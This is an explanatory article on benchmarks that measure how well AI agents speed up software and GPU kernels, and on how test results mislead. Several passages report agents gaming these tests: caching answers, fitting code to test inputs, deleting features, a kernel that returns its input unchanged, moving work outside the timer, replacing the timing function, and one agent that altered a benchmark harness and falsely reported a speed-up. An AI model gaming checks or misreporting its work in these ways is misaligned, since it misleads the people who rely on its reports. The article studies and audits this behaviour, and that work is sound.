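AI probably wrote a great deal of the checker, since Bun's bot makes far more commits than Sumner, but the exact share isn't clear. The checker is a port of typescript-go, Microsoft's rewrite of the TypeScript tools and the basis of the `tsc` that the checker competes with. It is therefore better evidence that Bun's team can speed up a good existing design than that agents can create one.

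### Agents asked to speed up existing programs

Several benchmarks measure how well agents can make working software faster. GSO, the oldest of the well-known ones, has 102 tasks from ten open-source projects. Each task starts from the code as it was just before a human programmer made it faster. Epoch AI's *GSO* explains that the agent gets a script that uses the slow code and must speed up that code without changing what the program does or tailoring it to the script. The attempt succeeds if the code is still correct and reaches at least 95% of the human's speed-up. The scoring tests are hidden and, according to *PerfAgent* (2026), exercise the code in a variety of ways.

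When *GSO* appeared in 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Late that year, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO. AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a Stanford page that collects the results, lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. Successors to both models have since been released.

Some of the apparent gains were not real improvements. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare agents' changes with the human ones and vote several times on whether each was an attempt to game the benchmark. On average, it flagged 30% of attempts, and 18% of all attempts were tricks that passed the correctness tests. Agents stored answers for reuse, fitted the code to the tests or deleted features. Most of these tricks were too crude to make the code as fast as a human expert's, so at the 95% threshold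 only 1% to 5% of attempts were still cheating. GSO now also has scores that exclude successes judged dishonest.

Two later benchmarks measure speed differently. SWE-Perf, with 140 tasks, times the projects' own unit tests before and after the change. SWE-fficiency, with 498 tasks, uses workloads chosen to be slow and divides the agent's speed-up by the human expert's.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether even the experts' changes were reliably faster. They ran all of them three times on each of four kinds of cloud computer, and applied each benchmark's own rule for what counts as an improvement:

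| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's change always faster than the original | Always met the benchmark's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf's median expert change reduced running time by only 0.03%, while repeated timings of the same task typically varied by 1.41 percentage points. The timings weren't especially noisy, but the improvements were almost too small to measure. The other two benchmarks had median reductions of more than 50%. Ordinary unit tests make a poor workload because they are short and often spend little time in the improved code.

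A benchmark's score also depends on how it combines results across tasks. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and the lowest possible ratio is 0.001. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the lowest ratio on one scores 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33, despite matching the expert on 99.8% of the tasks. Among eight published entries, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum. GPT-5 ranked second of those eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO.

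A heavy penalty for one very bad result may be right for a company whose whole service stops if one operation becomes very slow, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what an agent usually achieves. The highest score among the eight entries was only 0.225. Yet when Chen and colleagues looked across ten public entries, at least one had matched or beaten the expert on 384 of the 450 tasks with reliable timings in GSO and SWE-fficiency. No single agent did that well, but a team that ran several and kept the fastest correct result would come close.

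Accelerate Bench (November 2026) avoids using a human change as the target. Each of its 32 tasks is a complete scientific application, and the agent has eight hours to find out where the time goes and reduce it. The agent can run a public test as often as it likes. A private test, often with larger inputs, then produces the score, which is the share of the original running time that the agent saved:

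score = 1 − (new time / original time)

A program that runs twice as fast scores 50%, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 90%. A program that is incorrect or no faster scores zero.

| Agent's model | Average score | Correct and at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 71.9% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 53.1% |
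| Hy3 | 25.5% | 28.1% |

Opus 5.5 lost three runs because Anthropic's safety system stopped them, and it averages 65.6% when those tasks are excluded. Of the 512 programs that the 16 agents produced, 472 were correct. All of GPT-6.1 Terra's programs were correct, but it scored only 37.9%. A correctness test would have ranked it above most of the agents that saved more time.

Liu and colleagues also studied 480 runs by five agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. They varied only the build and runtime settings of one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original. At its fastest, the program processed several numbers at once and used four threads. With a single thread, processing several numbers at once made it slower.

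Improvements can depend on each other in the same way. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, an agent postponed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. By itself, this made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because it always needed the libraries. After another change made them usually unnecessary, postponing the loading made the program 6.4 times as fast. An engineer who tested each change separately and discarded those that made little difference would have lost most of the gain.

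Another agent spent its effort on a function that the finished program never called. It found the mistake only when it noticed that the compiled file hadn't changed. A faster function may not make the program any faster, so the final measurement should cover the whole task that a user waits for.

In ordinary projects, developers may not measure performance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of pull requests meant to improve performance, in which agents described some kind of validation in 45.7% of their requests, compared with 63.6% for humans. The human sample had only 83 requests, and some developers may have run tests without mentioning them. A maintainer could still reasonably reject any claim of a speed-up that comes without timings.

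Single results can mislead too, because the same agent may write a fast program one day and a slow one the next. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) repeated runs with identical settings to find out how much they vary. It gives the smallest ratio that a comparison across *n* programs would detect 80% of the time:

ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n)

Here σ is the spread between identical runs, on a logarithmic scale. With 40 programs, a test is likely to detect a difference between two agents only if one's code is at least 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the other's, depending on how much the runs vary. With 160 programs, that threshold falls to between about 1.14 and 1.41 times.

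Nearly all these benchmarks measure only time. *SWE-Opt* (2026) also tracks memory and varies the workload systematically, which is closer to what a buyer needs. An agent can often make a program faster by storing more in memory, and a benchmark that measures only time gives credit for the speedup without subtracting anything for the extra memory.

### Speed-ups that exist only in the test

A program can run faster in a test without running faster in actual use. The clearest examples come from GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do the heavy calculations in AI models. KernelBench tests whether a model can write faster versions of 250 such calculations written with PyTorch, a widely used library.

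*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these problems. Each model had five attempts at every problem, without feedback, and the fastest correct attempt counted. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. After the researchers fixed two faults in the test, that figure fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch, and no other model's average reached 1.

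The first fault was that KernelBench's baseline left off a PyTorch setting that users can switch on with one line of code. The setting lets recent NVIDIA processors multiply matrices much faster by rounding the numbers slightly. A generated kernel could therefore beat the baseline merely by rounding the same way.

The second fault was that every test input consisted of random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem requires ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. With no negative numbers in the test, returning the input unchanged gives the right answer. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test's and, if so, returned it unchanged. The measured speed-up was 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and the trick stopped working.

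GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. In a lower-precision format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on the middle level of difficulty. But 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use, which could prevent a large AI model from running on hardware where it used to fit.

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench changes the target instead. It estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly do each calculation, given the arithmetic involved and the data to be moved. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1:

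score = 1 / (1 + (kernel time − limit) / (baseline time − limit))

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware limit, so a large speed-up may reflect a slow baseline more than a good program.

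The benchmark's developers flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating while building it. Some moved the work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't measure. Others calculated the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the saved copy in the timed runs. A few replaced the timing function itself. The benchmark now uses fresh inputs for each run, checks that the timing code is unaltered, and has an AI model read every submission first.

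Agents that can test and revise their kernels do much better than models that answer once. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports that its AI-generated kernels led several public leaderboards on 30 October and matched or beat all seven published kernels from other systems in its comparison, by 39.4% on average. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), by contrast, human experts' kernels were 2.33 times as fast as the first correct versions that Claude Fable 5 wrote.

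Larger programs offer just as many chances to cheat, and the results look more convincing. In Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse*, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol spent a month building a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. Luu told the agent not to tailor the engine to the benchmark but otherwise left it alone. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard one on rebar, a respected benchmark suite.

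Luu then tried a second set of tests that the agent hadn't seen. The new engine was ten times slower than Rust's on the searches that finished, and some took so long that Luu gave up waiting. After Luu told it that its work would be judged on hidden tests, the agent narrowed the gap to 2.4 times. This worked better than telling the agent not to cheat, although Luu hasn't tried it often enough to know whether it usually does.

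The original claim was also false on the rebar benchmark itself. The agent had changed how rebar called its engine in a way that allowed extra shortcuts. With that corrected, the engine was 1.5 times slower than Rust's. A few hours later the agent announced another improvement, and a minute of checking showed that one search returned its answer without looking at the text.

Luu says these figures come from a quick write-up and may contain further mistakes. They are still useful because they show that a month of unsupervised work produced an impressive number that was wrong for two separate reasons. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem across a wider set of programs, where some of the largest speed-ups were shortcuts specific to the benchmark. It therefore also audits how the agent got its result.

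A buyer can do the same on a small scale by keeping one workload secret, with different data from the examples the developer has seen, and timing the program on it. If the speed-up disappears, it was specific to those examples.

### Whether speed can wait

Many developers would get the answers right first and worry about speed afterwards. This approach has become easier to defend now that agents are good at optimisation. The two best agents in Accelerate Bench at least doubled the speed of more than two-thirds of the programs, in eight hours each and without anybody telling them where to look. A slow program that gives the right answers is also useful because developers can check a faster version's output against it.

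Optimising too early can do harm, because fast code is often harder to read and each change can break something. In one of Accelerate Bench's programs, a compiler option that tunes the code for a particular processor changed 662 of 868 output values, until the agent turned off one way of combining multiplication and addition. Much software is fast enough without optimisation, and the clinic gains nothing if its system finds a patient in 5 milliseconds instead of 50.

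The other view is that slowness is often a sign of inadequate testing. Anyone who had stored a realistic amount of data in the AI-written database would have noticed the slow lookups almost at once, so it seems that nobody had. The tests presumably used small tables or ignored time, and they may have missed other problems too.

Some slow programs also can't become fast without a new design. The inefficient output of Carlini's C compiler may be an example, since fixes kept breaking working features. The optimisation benchmarks don't show whether agents could speed up such a program, because they mostly start from mature software that people designed. An agent that doubles the speed of a well-organised simulation may do much worse with disorganised code it wrote itself.

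The doubling test helps show which speed problems can wait. If a program always takes three times as long as a competing program, the owner can put up with it or buy a faster computer. If its running time quadruples whenever the data doubles, a computer twice as fast will handle only 41% more data in the same time, and the problem will return within a year or two at a growing business.

A buyer can tell from poor scaling how bad the delay will get, but not how hard it will be to fix. A full table scan may come from one missing condition in the code that decides how to run a query, or from a database with no usable index. The quickest way to find out may be to give an agent a day to repair it, then rerun the correctness tests and the doubling test on data the agent hasn't seen. If lookups speed up and everything else still works, the fault was probably local. If the agent has to rewrite half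 the program, or each repair slows down or breaks something else, the fault is probably in the design, and the buyer has found this out before depending on the software.
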